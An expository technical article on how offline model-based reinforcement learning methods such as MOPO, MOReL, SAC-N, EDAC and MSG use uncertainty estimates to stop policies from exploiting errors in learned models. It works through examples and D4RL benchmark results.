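# Soft penalties, worst-case bounds and hard stops: how to use uncertainty when a policy is trained on a learned model

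## How a policy exploits a learned model

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past behaviour, without trying anything out while it learns. Researchers want to use it in driving, medicine and robotics, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. A hospital may hold years of treatment records and want a better treatment rule, but it cannot let a half-trained program experiment on patients.

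In reinforcement learning, a program observes a state s at each step (for a robot, its joint angles and speeds), takes an action a (torques at the motors) and receives a reward r, a number that measures how well the step went. The rule that picks actions is the policy. A good policy has a high return, which is the sum of future rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The value function Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A neural network usually learns Q by bootstrapping, which means updating one value estimate from another. Training moves Q(s,a) towards r + γQ(s′,a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there.

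In the offline version, as described in *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), the program has only a dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′) that some other policy produced. Model-based methods first fit a dynamics model to this dataset, typically a network that outputs a probability distribution over s′ given s and a. They then use the model as a simulator to generate rollouts, which are sequences of imagined steps. Much of the work builds on MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) summarises. MBPO starts from a state in the dataset, runs the model forward k steps under the current policy, stores the result, and updates the policy on real and imagined steps together. This lets the policy learn about actions that nobody recorded, but the model's predictions are least reliable for those actions.

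### Why maximising selects the favourable errors

In a simple example, one state has three actions, A, B and C. The dataset contains A so often that its estimate is exact. It contains B fairly often, so B's estimate is off by 0.5, and C hardly ever, so C's estimate is off by 4. The estimates for B and C are each as likely to be too high as too low.

| Action | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
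| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 3.5 or 4.5 |
| C | 3 | −1 or 7 |

Each action's estimate is right on average, but the highest estimate is too high on average. Half of the time C's error is positive and C wins with an estimate of 7, although its true value is 3. Otherwise A wins with 5, which is its true value. The winning estimate therefore averages 6, while the true value of the winning action averages 4, which is less than the 5 that always choosing A would have given. Taking the maximum was enough to cause this, without any deliberate search for errors. It favoured C, the action with the least data, because C's estimate had the largest errors.

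Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes the same upward bias in experiments that adopt whichever treatment had the best average. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) calls it the "Optimizer's Curse", after Smith and Winkler (2006). A model that is good overall does not necessarily prevent it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the fitted model is accurate, stable and calibrated, and the past data come from random assignment, yet the option that the model ranks highest has a true outcome of zero. Optimisation moves the decision into a region with little data, where the model happens to be badly wrong. The case is stylised, but similar errors also occur in ordinary linear regression with many variables.

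Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse in two ways. Each imagined step starts where the previous one ended, so one error in the policy's favor can carry it into states even further from the data. Bootstrapping also passes an inflated Q-value back to every state that leads to it. An online learner would eventually visit the overestimated state and correct the error. Offline, as An, Moon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, no feedback from the environment corrects it.

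A policy can gain predicted reward by going where the learned model errs in its favour, which is usually called model exploitation. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work by Ross and Bagnell showing that, in the worst case, plain planning in a model learned offline can end up arbitrarily far from the best policy. Yu and colleagues ran MBPO offline without any safeguard on two tasks and found that it substantially outperformed SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard method without a model. *Uncertainty-driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) cites Yu and colleagues for the claim that MBPO "fails" offline, which is harsher than what they say. Using a model without a safeguard is risky but can still help, and adding a safeguard can lose some of that benefit.

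### Estimating what the model does not know

Many of the remedies rely on a number u(s,a) that is meant to be large where the model is unreliable. A common way to get this number is to train an ensemble of models on the same data from different random initial weights, then measure how much their predictions for (s,a) differ. The models make similar predictions where data are plentiful, but where data are scarce, their predictions differ because they still depend on the initial weights.

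This disagreement is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and would shrink with more of it, rather than randomness in the world. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that separates the two, although it uses the example for another purpose. A gambler has two slot machines, and the dataset records only machine 0, which pays out at random half of the time. The models in an ensemble trained on this data agree closely about machine 0's average payout, even though each pull is unpredictable. They disagree sharply about the untried machine 1, where the estimated uncertainty is about ten times larger.

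Kidambi and colleagues measure uncertainty as the largest distance between any two ensemble members' predictions. Yu and colleagues use the largest spread that any single member predicts for the next state, which also includes real randomness. Zhang and colleagues tried both kinds of measure and saw little difference in performance, at least on their benchmark tasks.

A more serious weakness is that ensemble members can agree on a wrong prediction. They are trained on the same data and usually share an architecture, so they can make the same mistake when they extrapolate. This can create a blind spot, a region where the model is wrong but u is low. An and colleagues describe one way this happens in ensembles of Q networks. If the members match on the recorded actions and their slopes also point the same way, their predictions stay close together along some direction away from the data. A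 penalty based on disagreement is then small for actions in that direction.

### Four ways to use the estimate

Given u(s,a), the methods differ in what they do with it.

- A soft penalty replaces the reward by r(s,a) − λu(s,a), where λ sets the strength. This is the rule in MOPO.
- A lower confidence bound replaces a value estimate by m − βσ, where m is the mean of the ensemble's predictions and σ their standard deviation.
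- A halt state is an extra state with reward −κ that the policy can never leave. If u(s,a) exceeds a threshold τ, the next state is the halt state. This is the rule in MOReL.
- A truncated rollout stops the simulation once uncertainty passes a threshold and keeps the steps imagined so far as training data.

For a single decision, a soft penalty with u = σ and λ = β gives the estimate m − βσ, which is exactly the lower confidence bound. If the errors follow a normal distribution and σ is accurate, the true value falls below this estimate about 16 per cent of the time at β = 1, about 2 per cent at β = 2 and about 0.1 per cent at β = 3. Raising β therefore brings the estimate closer to a worst case without changing the formula. An and colleagues show that, under the same normal assumption, the ensemble minimum (the lowest prediction among the members) is also approximately the mean minus a multiple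 of σ, and that the multiple grows with the number of members.

Over many steps, a soft penalty matches a worst-case bound less closely, because it penalizes each uncertain step separately. The standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations, so if the errors are in the rewards, penalizing each step is at least as cautious as using one bound on the total with the same multiplier. The literature still treats the two as one family. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) describes a method called VI-LCB that subtracts a penalty at every value update and has "lower confidence bound" in its full name. Offline methods subtract this kind of term, while online methods often add a similar one as a bonus to encourage the policy to try new things.

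Moving from a mild penalty to an inflated bound changes only how heavily uncertainty is penalized. A halt or a cut changes what happens next in the simulation, which no setting of β does. Suppose a policy must take one uncertain step that earns nothing, then returns to familiar states and earns 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value of those later rewards is 0.99 × 100 = 99.

| Rule applied at the uncertain step | Value of taking it |
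|---|---|
| Soft penalty with λu = 5 | 94 |
| Episode ends, future worth zero | 0 |
| Halt state with κ = 1 | −99 |
| Rollout cut, future estimated by Q | 99 if Q is right |

The soft penalty subtracts 5 from the policy's reward and lets it continue. Yu and colleagues describe a potential advantage of this over MOReL, which is that the policy may take a few risky actions and then return to the region of low uncertainty. Under the halt state, the policy loses all reward after that step, however large it would have been. But the halt rule applies no penalty below τ, whereas a soft penalty reduces the reward for every action with any uncertainty. He writes both methods as penalties on the reward, with MOReL's jumping from zero to a maximum at the threshold. That is a fair description of the reward, but the loss from halting comes mostly from the later reward that the policy can no longer collect.

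### Termination and truncation

The last row of the table looks odd beside the others. A cut rollout sounds severe, yet by itself it subtracts nothing.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a widely used reinforcement learning library, distinguishes termination from truncation. Termination means that the episode has really ended, so the value of everything afterwards is zero. Truncation means that the simulation stopped at an arbitrary point in a task that would have continued, so the learner must bootstrap from an estimate of future value. In the paper's example of a race, if crossing the line terminates the episode, a driver loses nothing by crossing it in a state that would lead to a crash a second later. If the line only truncates the episode, the driver has a reason to cross it in a state fit for further racing.

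A halt state is termination with an adjustable penalty. Towers and colleagues note that theory usually represents termination as an absorbing state with reward zero. MOReL uses a reward of −κ instead, because zero deters the policy only when continuing would have been worth more than zero. In a task whose rewards are mostly negative, the policy would learn to head for the uncertain region if ending there were worth zero, since that would be better than continuing.

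Confusing truncation with termination harms learning even when no uncertainty estimate is involved. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that learners should bootstrap whenever an episode stops only because time ran out, and *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from doing so, especially on tasks where the simulated robot often reaches the time limit. The distinction matters more when a method truncates a rollout because of uncertainty, since a Q network must then estimate the value of a state that the method has just judged too uncertain to simulate from. Some methods therefore combine truncation with a penalty. Zhang and colleagues apply a soft penalty up to the cut, and their theory subtracts a further κ at the cut.

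### The common test bed

Most experiments on these methods use D4RL, a collection of datasets and tasks that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. In the most relevant tasks here, a simulated robot must move forward. The three robots are HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; Hopper, which has one leg; and Walker2d, which walks on two. HalfCheetah episodes end only at a time limit, which is 1,000 steps by default. Hopper and Walker2d episodes also end when the robot in effect falls over, so a learner encounters terminations in these tasks even without a halt rule.

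Each robot comes with datasets of different grades:

- Random holds a million steps from an untrained policy.
- Medium holds a million steps from a policy whose training stopped part-way.
- Medium-replay, which several papers call "mixed", holds everything recorded on the way to that medium level: about 201,000 steps for Hopper and 101,000 for each of the others.
- Medium-expert holds two million steps, half of them from an expert.

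The score is 100 × (return − random return)/(expert return − random return), so 0 matches random actions and 100 matches a trained expert. Scores can fall outside that range.

Each method trains a policy on the dataset alone, and researchers then run the finished policy in the real simulator. Exploitation shows up as a gap between the return the learned model predicted and the return in the simulator. The scores call for some caution. Fu and colleagues warn that tuning a method's settings inside the simulator, which a hospital could not do, gives an over-optimistic picture, and λ, β and τ are such settings. They also found that the algorithms they tested did best on data from trained policies, and most of these robot datasets contain that kind of data.

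### Reduced or moved, and at what cost

In the example with three actions, B's estimate is 4.5 and C's is 7. A well-calibrated ensemble would give u = 0.5 for B and u = 4 for C. A soft penalty with λ = 1 would then lower C to 3, and a threshold of τ = 1 would remove C. Either way, the program would correctly pick A.

If C is in a blind spot, with u = 0.3, the threshold leaves its value at 7. The soft penalty lowers it to 6.7, which still beats A. Rejecting C would take a λ above about 6.7, which would lower B from 4.5 to about 1.2. In a state without A, the program would then reject B for any safe action worth more than about 1.2. Lowering τ below 0.3 would also stop C, but it would stop B before reaching that point.

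The penalty can also cause over-conservatism, where the agent is so cautious that it rejects good actions. In the slot machine example, Ni and colleagues' agent always plays machine 0 if λ is large enough. That is the right choice if machine 1 pays out less than half of the time. If machine 1 pays out more often, the agent never discovers it. An agent trained without the penalty, which can take account of earlier payouts once it is in use, tries both machines and settles on the better one.

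Evaluating each method therefore requires checking whether it reduces exploitation or only moves it to the blind spots and the zone just under the threshold, and how much good behaviour is lost.

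## MOPO: subtracting uncertainty from the reward

MOPO is MBPO with the soft penalty λu(s,a) subtracted from the reward of every imagined step. Yu and colleagues derive this subtraction from a lower bound on the policy's return in the real environment. The derivation also shows how large the penalty must be for the bound to hold.

### From the model's error to a bound on the return

A policy's return in the learned model differs from its return in the real world. The telescoping lemma expresses this difference as a sum of single-step errors.

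The proof imagines a series of hybrid runs. Hybrid run j uses the learned model for the first j steps and the real world from then on, so run 0 is entirely real, and the runs become entirely imagined as j grows. Runs j and j + 1 differ in a single transition, which the world produces in one and the model in the other. Let V(s) be the real return from state s onwards under this policy. The effect of swapping that one transition is then, apart from discounting,

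G(s,a) = (average V(s′) when the model produces s′) − (average V(s′) when the world produces s′).

Adding up the differences between neighbouring runs cancels everything except the two ends:

model return − true return = γ × (expected discounted sum of G along an imagined rollout).

For example, suppose a model predicts that a robot will land on its feet, in a state worth 80, but the robot will actually fall into a state worth 10. G is then 70. If this is the first step and the model is right about everything else, it overstates the return by 0.99 × 70 = 69.3, and subtracting 69.3 from the reward at that step would correct the error exactly. If the model predicts the wrong next state but the two states are worth the same, G is zero and no correction is needed.

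Nobody can compute G offline, because V is the return in the real world, so Yu and colleagues replace G with an upper bound. They first take its absolute value, which treats errors that make the model too pessimistic as dangerous too. They then bound |G| by a constant c times the total variation distance between the model's distribution over next states and the real one. This distance is roughly the largest disagreement between the two distributions about the probability of any event. If rewards have absolute value at most r_max, values have absolute value at most r_max/(1 − γ), so c can be r_max/(1 − γ).

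Finally, suppose that u(s,a) is at least as large as this distance. Setting λ = γc gives

true return ≥ expected discounted sum of (r − λu) along an imagined rollout.

A policy that earns a high penalised return in the model must then earn at least as much in reality.

The argument depends on that last assumption. Yu and colleagues call u an admissible error estimator if it bounds the model's error for every state and action. For one fixed policy, it might do no harm if u were too low in a few places, since it could be too high elsewhere along the path and make up the difference. But training compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest penalised return. This is another case of the winner's curse, because the selection favours policies whose paths run through places where u is too low.

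### What the guarantee is worth

Let ε(π) be the expected discounted sum of u along the imagined rollouts of a policy π. If u is admissible, the policy that maximises the penalised return has a true return of at least

true return of π − 2λε(π), for every policy π.

The proof uses the fact that the learned policy maximises the penalised return. Its penalised return is therefore at least that of π, and its true return is at least its penalised return. The penalised return of π is its model return minus λε(π), and its model return can fall short of its true return by at most another λε(π). The learned policy's true return is therefore at least the true return of π minus 2λε(π).

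MOPO is therefore guaranteed to do at least nearly as well as any policy that stays where uncertainty is low. The policy that collected the data should be one of these, since the model learned from its transitions, so MOPO should roughly match or beat it. If the best possible policy passes through states that the data barely cover, the guarantee only loosely limits how far MOPO can fall short of it.

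The theorem's guarantee can be too loose to be useful. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, c is 100 and λ is 99. If u is 0.01 at every step, ε is 1 and the permitted loss is 198, although no policy can earn more than 100. To reduce the permitted loss to 10, u would have to be about 0.0005 at every step. The theorem justifies subtracting uncertainty from the reward, but it does not predict how well a policy trained on a realistic model will do.

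### The working version

In the experiments, Yu and colleagues trained seven networks and kept the five that best predicted 1,000 held-out transitions. They acknowledged that their u, the largest spread that any network predicts, has no theoretical guarantee, and treated λ as a setting to tune. They tried λ = 1 and λ = 5 with rollouts of one and five steps, and reported the combination with the best final score. On two datasets they used other values of λ, 0.5 and 2. All these values are far below 99, though the comparison is loose because u is now a spread in the units of the state rather than a difference in probability.

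The theory's bound also concerns imagined rollouts that go on indefinitely, while MOPO's rollouts on D4RL stop after five steps, or after one on four of the twelve datasets. Every rollout starts from a recorded state, so the policy never trains on an imagined state more than five steps from the data, regardless of the value of u there. MOPO is known for its soft penalty, but this limit is a hard cut, or a truncation in the terms used earlier.

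Some of the protection therefore comes from the cut, and comparing MOPO with MBPO helps separate its effect from that of the penalty. MBPO has no penalty, and it used the same rollout length as MOPO on ten of the twelve datasets. MOPO scored higher on eleven of the twelve, with the largest gain on HalfCheetah medium-expert, from 9.7 to 63.3. The exception was Hopper medium-expert, where MBPO scored 56.0 and MOPO 23.7, while a policy that imitated the data scored 111.9. Repeated training runs varied a lot (the standard deviation of the 63.3 is 38), so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

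Yu and colleagues also removed the penalty from MOPO itself. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, the average return was 6,406 with the penalty and 6,409 without it, but the standard deviation across runs rose from 35 to 429. On Walker2d medium-replay, the average fell from 1,916 to 1,421.

The penalty seems to matter more when good behaviour lies outside the data. Yu and colleagues built two such tasks by changing the reward after collecting the data. In the first, the robot in the data runs, and the new reward adds a bonus for height, so the policy has to learn to jump. In the second, a four-legged robot has learned to run straight ahead, and the new reward is for running at a 30-degree angle.

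| Task | Best recorded run | MOPO | MOPO without penalty | MBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 1,809 | 4,017 | −981 | 2,971 |
| Run at 30 degrees | 2,312 | 2,531 | 19 | 14 |

MOPO beat the best recorded run on both tasks, so the penalty did not confine it to the data. But it is hard to tell how much the penalty contributed on the jumping task. Yu and colleagues describe MBPO as essentially MOPO without the penalty, yet MBPO and MOPO with the penalty removed ended almost 4,000 points apart. At 45 degrees, MOPO scored 2,571, below the best recorded run of 3,169, and at 60 and 90 degrees it failed.

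Yu and colleagues also tried replacing u with the model's true prediction error, which they could compute because they had the simulator. This raised the return on HalfCheetah medium-replay from 6,406 to 6,984 and slightly lowered it on the jumping task. They take the small gap as a sign that their estimate works well. It may also mean that the error in the next state, even when known exactly, is not quite the right thing to penalise.

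### When a few risky steps pay off

The earlier example illustrates Yu and colleagues' argument for a soft penalty over a halt state. With a penalty of 5, the uncertain step was still worth 94 because the policy continued and collected the later rewards.

How good this valuation is depends on how often the robot really gets back to familiar states. Suppose it succeeds with probability p and otherwise falls and earns nothing, while the model predicts certain success. The step is really worth 99p, so a penalty of 5 offsets the model's error only if p is at least about 0.95. In that range, the soft penalty is better than a halt rule, which would discard an action worth 94 or more. The step is worth only 49.5 at p = 0.5 and nothing at p = 0, but in both cases the policy still values it at 94 and chooses it over a safe alternative worth 60.

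The weakness is that the model itself predicts the return to familiar states. Once the imagined robot has "landed", its surroundings look familiar, u is low and the penalty stops. The policy is penalised once for an error that lets it collect imagined reward for ever. When p = 0, G at the uncertain step is 100, so the penalty would have to be 99 to cancel it. The theory's λ is so large because it allows for a single wrong transition that loses all future reward.

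A soft penalty therefore suits tasks in which mistakes are small or the robot can recover from them. When a mistake is permanent in reality but the model predicts a recovery, the policy can accept the penalty and make the mistake anyway if the predicted reward is high enough. Raising λ makes this less likely, but it also increases the penalty on every other uncertain step, including those that would have worked out.

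Yu and colleagues did not compare MOPO with MOReL to test this advantage, and their benchmark rollouts are so short that it has little chance to appear. In a five-step rollout, the policy has to leave the familiar region and come back before the rollout ends. In a one-step rollout it cannot come back at all, so the Q network has to estimate the value of coming back.

### Real legged robots

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, applied the same penalty to much longer rollouts and then to two physical robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. The policies learned to walk at a commanded velocity entirely from recorded data.

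Their dynamics model takes the last 32 observations, predicts the next one and then feeds its predictions back in. Five output heads share one recurrent network, and u is the variance between the heads' predicted means. Unlike MOPO's u, it leaves out the randomness that each head predicts. In a test on ANYmal data, u rose with the model's actual error as the rollout got longer. The shared network is a possible weakness, because an error there can affect all five heads without raising u.

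To train the policy, Li and colleagues replaced SAC with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which learns from fresh rollouts of the current policy and which roboticists often use for walking. They call the combination MOPO-PPO. Each training round simulated 4,096 robots for 100 steps, or two seconds of walking. With rollouts this long, the penalty has to provide much of the protection against model errors that MOPO's five-step limit provided. Training still uses some hard stopping, since the model also predicts failures and a rollout ends when it predicts one.

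Li and colleagues then varied λ:

| λ | During training in the model | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | High imagined reward | Unstable gait, frequent collisions |
| 1.0 | Imagined reward rises steadily, uncertainty stays under control | Stable walking |
| 2.0 | Policy stays where uncertainty is low | Stands still or barely moves |

The policy in the top row exploits the model's errors and the one in the bottom row is too conservative, although their λ values differ only by a factor of ten. The usable range is narrower than that, since Li and colleagues report failures for every λ up to 0.5 and excessive caution from 2.0 upwards. Imagined reward would not have revealed the right setting, because it was also high for the policies that crashed. The difference appeared when the policies ran under real dynamics, a test that offline learning is meant to avoid.

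Li and colleagues set λ to 1.0 and measured performance on the physical ANYmal for several mixtures of simulated and real training data, each totalling a million transitions. The policy that had collected the real data scored 0.79 on their normalised scale.

| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
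| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

For comparison, a standard policy trained by trial and error in a carefully tuned simulator scored 0.88. MOPO-PPO beat that score only with the help of about an hour of real data, which the standard policy never had, and scored lower with simulated data alone.

Adding more real data after that first hour made the results worse. Li and colleagues explain that the robot was walking competently when the data was recorded, so the recordings contain few risky moments and give the model little data for learning what a fall looks like. A penalty can steer the policy away from states where the model's predictions about falling are uncertain, but it can't supply the missing examples of falls. A policy that avoids every such state may also be able to do very little.

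In simulation, the methods without a penalty also failed badly at walking, with collisions and falls. On a robot-arm task, where the data covered the relevant movements well, leaving out the penalty did less harm.

### Penalising the value instead of the state

MOPO's u measures how uncertain the next state is, while G in the telescoping lemma measures how much an error changes the value, so u can be large when G is small, or the reverse. For example, the model's predictions may be split between two equally good footholds for a robot, and MOPO penalises the step even though the value is the same at either one. In another step, the predictions may vary by only a centimetre, which gives a small penalty even if that difference determines whether the robot falls.

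Sun and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with MOBILE. It draws ten possible next states from the model, computes the value target r + γQ(s′,a′) for each, and uses the variance of the ten results as the penalty. Uncertainty that does not affect the value therefore adds no penalty. However, the penalty can miss errors in Q, which is also learned. If Q assigns the same inflated value to all ten states, the variance is zero. *VIPO* (2025), one version of which keeps MOBILE's penalty, adds a term for inconsistent values to the dynamics model's training loss.

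*Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir, 2024) compares the two penalties on the twelve D4RL datasets. MOPO averages 67.6 and MOBILE 79.8. On Hopper medium, MOPO scores 62.8 with a standard deviation of 38, and MOBILE scores 103.6 with a standard deviation of 1. But the MOPO scores in Yu and colleagues' paper average only about 37. Akgül and colleagues took most of their MOPO results from the logs of a newer software library, and the differences in implementation and dataset version seem to have affected the scores more than the choice of penalty did.

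MOBILE's penalty is imprecise because ten draws give only a rough estimate of a variance. If the values follow a normal distribution, the estimate is below 37 per cent of the true variance one time in twenty. To make the penalty large enough nineteen times in twenty, one has to multiply it by about 2.7, which makes the average penalty 2.7 times what an exact estimate would require. The policy then becomes more cautious even though the actual uncertainty has not increased. Akgül and colleagues make this argument in general terms and add that a noisy penalty slows learning.

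Their own method, MOMBO, avoids the draws by treating the next state as normally distributed and using formulas to carry the mean and variance through each layer of the Q network. The new target is r + γμ − βγσ, a lower confidence bound, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the network's output. MOMBO's final scores are no better than MOBILE's (79.5 on average), but it reaches them sooner. In a test where 99 per cent of the data came from a random policy and all three methods used the same penalty coefficient, rather than one tuned for each, MOMBO scored 37.0, MOBILE 32.4 and MOPO 27.9.

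Akgül and colleagues also checked how often each penalty was at least as large as the actual error in the value target, which is close to the assumption behind MOPO's guarantee. Depending on the dataset, this was true at 1 to 14 per cent of the steps they checked for MOPO, 3 to 85 per cent for MOBILE and 16 to 74 per cent for MOMBO. The average penalty was smaller than the average error for all three methods on every dataset, so these measurements show no sign of the excess caution that a noisy penalty could cause.

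If the condition for MOPO's guarantee fails at most steps, the guarantee is unlikely to explain MOPO's scores. More likely, the penalty helps by making uncertain actions less attractive than familiar ones, which only requires u to rank them roughly in the right order.

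## SAC-N and other methods that optimise a worst-case value

MOPO subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the model's best guess. Another option is to train the policy on the lowest value that any member of an ensemble predicts, as An and colleagues did in SAC-N. SAC-N has no dynamics model and learns only from recorded transitions, but the policy can still exploit errors in the Q networks, which have to estimate values for many actions that the dataset does not contain.

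SAC already keeps two Q networks and trains both towards the lower of their two predictions, a technique called clipped double Q-learning. SAC-N raises the number from two to N. Leaving out SAC's bonus for varied actions, training moves every network's Q(s,a) towards

r + γ × (lowest of the N predictions for s′ and a′),

where r and s′ come from the dataset and a′ from the current policy. The policy then learns to pick the action whose lowest prediction is highest. Later work applies the same minimum to rollouts from a learned model, in a method called RAVL, and to reward models for language models.

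The networks disagree most where data are scarce, so the minimum mainly lowers the values of unrecorded actions. An and colleagues measured the gap between the average and lowest predictions of ten networks on HalfCheetah medium. Throughout training, the gap was much larger for random actions than for the recorded policy's actions, and this difference grew with N.

Across 18 D4RL datasets, SAC-N had an average score of 84.5, compared with 73.7 for CQL (conservative Q-learning), 49.9 for a policy that imitated the data and 16.2 for plain SAC. CQL lowers the values of the policy's own actions relative to recorded ones, without estimating uncertainty. Plain SAC beat SAC-N on only two datasets, both for HalfCheetah. One contained random behaviour and the other contained an expert's full training history, so both covered many different actions.

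### How far below the mean the minimum lies

Suppose the predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The lower of two draws X and Y equals (X + Y)/2 − |X − Y|/2. The first term has mean m. The difference X − Y is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1.41σ, and the absolute value of such a variable averages 0.80 times its standard deviation. The expected minimum is therefore m − ½ × 0.80 × 1.41σ, or m − 0.56σ.

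For larger N, the chance that all the draws exceed m + xσ is (1 − Φ(x))^N, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Averaging numerically over this distribution gives the expected minimum.

| Networks | Expected minimum | Chance that the true value is lower still |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | m − 0.56σ | 33% |
| 10 | m − 1.54σ | 9% |
| 500 | m − 3.04σ | 0.2% |

The last column is calculated as if the true value were one more draw from the same distribution, which gives it a probability of 1/(N + 1) of being the lowest of the N + 1 draws. This assumption fails if all the networks make the same mistake, and adding more networks does not fix the problem.

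In SAC-N the number of networks therefore sets β, which is expensive, since fifty times as many networks only double it.

### Ensemble sizes and the diversity term

An and colleagues chose N separately for each robot. They also tested EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), which adds a term to SAC-N so that it needs fewer networks.

| Task | Networks in SAC-N | Networks in EDAC |
|---|---|---|
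| HalfCheetah | 10 | 10 |
| Walker2d | 20, or 100 on expert data | 10 |
| Hopper | 200 or 500 | 50 |
| Robot hand | 100 | 20 or 50 |

Datasets that held a policy's training history needed five or fewer networks, fewer than the table shows. However, *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that SAC-N often needs a large ensemble for stable performance.

An and colleagues attribute the large ensembles needed for Hopper to the blind spot described earlier, in which the networks' slopes point the same way. If the networks' predictions agree at a recorded action and the policy moves a small distance k away from it, the variance of the predictions becomes k² times the variance of the slopes in that direction. When the slopes are nearly equal, the minimum prediction can rise with the average.

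EDAC's extra term penalises similarity between the networks' slopes at recorded actions, after scaling each slope to length one. If the scaled slopes average to zero, there is no direction in which every network predicts a rise, so moving a short distance from the recorded action cannot raise the minimum. An and colleagues varied the weight on this term for Hopper while keeping the number of networks at 50.

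| Hopper dataset | No diversity term | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Medium | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| Medium-replay | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 |
| Expert | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |

Without the term, SAC-N with 50 networks failed on the medium and expert data, which come from a single policy and cover few actions. The term fixed this but hurt results on random data, probably because it keeps the policy near recorded actions, which helps only if those actions are good. At a weight of 5, it also ruined the result on medium-replay, where the policy had done well without it.

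Increasing disagreement everywhere did not work. When An and colleagues directly raised the variance of the predictions at recorded actions for Walker2d expert, the best return was 511, compared with 5,236 for EDAC. At the strongest setting, the standard deviation was 10.6 at recorded actions and 15.1 at random ones, a much smaller difference than EDAC's 1.2 and 10.5. As with MOPO, the uncertainty estimate has to separate familiar actions from unfamiliar ones, and its overall size matters less.

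Extra networks can also make a cautious method worse. When An and colleagues raised the number of networks in CQL from 2 to 100, its score on Hopper medium fell from 61.9 to 43.7. CQL already lowers the values of unrecorded actions, and taking the minimum over 100 networks lowers them further.

### Shared and independent targets

All the networks in SAC-N train towards the same target, which includes the minimum over their predictions. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argue in *Why So Pessimistic?* that sharing a target is a mistake. In their method, MSG (model standard-deviation gradients), network i trains towards r + γQᵢ(s′,a′), using only its own prediction. MSG combines the networks' predictions only when it updates the policy, using the lower confidence bound m − βσ.

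With independent targets, each network makes its own estimate of all future rewards, so σ measures how much the networks differ about everything the policy will meet from that state on. Ghasemipour and colleagues illustrate this with positions on a line from −1 to 1, where the policy always moves right towards a reward and the dataset has a gap in the middle. The networks' estimates differ widely to the left of the gap, even where data are plentiful, because the policy still has to cross it. They differ much less to the right of the gap.

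With shared targets, σ reflects only the disagreement from fitting the current target. Bootstrapping then adds up these one-step deductions, and the total can have the wrong sign. This can happen because lowering a neural network's target for one action can raise its prediction for another, much as pulling down the left end of a fitted straight line raises the right end when data hold the line in place near its middle.

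Suppose the ensemble's deduction is 1 at action A and 2 at action B, and each unit taken off B adds 0.9 to the estimate for A. The total deduction at A is then 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the pessimistic estimate is 0.8 higher than it would be without pessimism. With independent targets, the same two errors combine inside one standard deviation, which is √(1² + 1.8²) = 2.06 if the errors are unrelated. Because a standard deviation can never be negative, deducting it cannot raise the estimate.

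Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the general result for infinitely wide networks. They also ran 1,000 simulations with linear models and random data, and discarded those in which value estimates could diverge. Of the rest, 221 produced a bonus instead of a penalty for at least one action. The failure is therefore easy to construct, though simulations on random data are weak evidence of how often it occurs in real tasks. In the example with positions on a line, shared targets gave a reasonable lower bound.

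The clearest practical difference was on AntMaze, a set of D4RL tasks in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze and receives a reward only near the goal. The table gives scores for the largest maze and includes IQL (implicit Q-learning), the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

| Dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
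| Diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

When Ghasemipour and colleagues switched to shared targets, the method failed completely on the AntMaze tasks they tested, with both 4 and 64 networks, whether the target used the minimum or a lower confidence bound. In these tasks, value has to pass back from the goal through many bootstrapped steps, and errors in the target can build up along the way.

Results on the simpler walking robots are mixed. A shared minimum did as well as MSG with four networks, but with 64 its performance dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets. SAC-N also shares its targets, yet An and colleagues obtained high scores with as many as 500 networks. They tuned N for each robot, which may account for part of the difference. Sharing targets can work, but the number of networks must then be chosen more carefully.

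MSG used β = 4 or β = 8. If σ were accurate and the errors normally distributed, the true value would fall below the bound about once in 30,000 cases at β = 4, and less than once in a quadrillion at β = 8. Maze tasks don't require that much confidence, so σ is probably too small and a large β makes up for it. On seven of the nine maze tasks, the best version with 64 networks also included a CQL-style term that favours recorded actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that such a term is necessary when a dataset contains only good behaviour, because the ensemble then has no examples from which to predict how bad the alternatives are.

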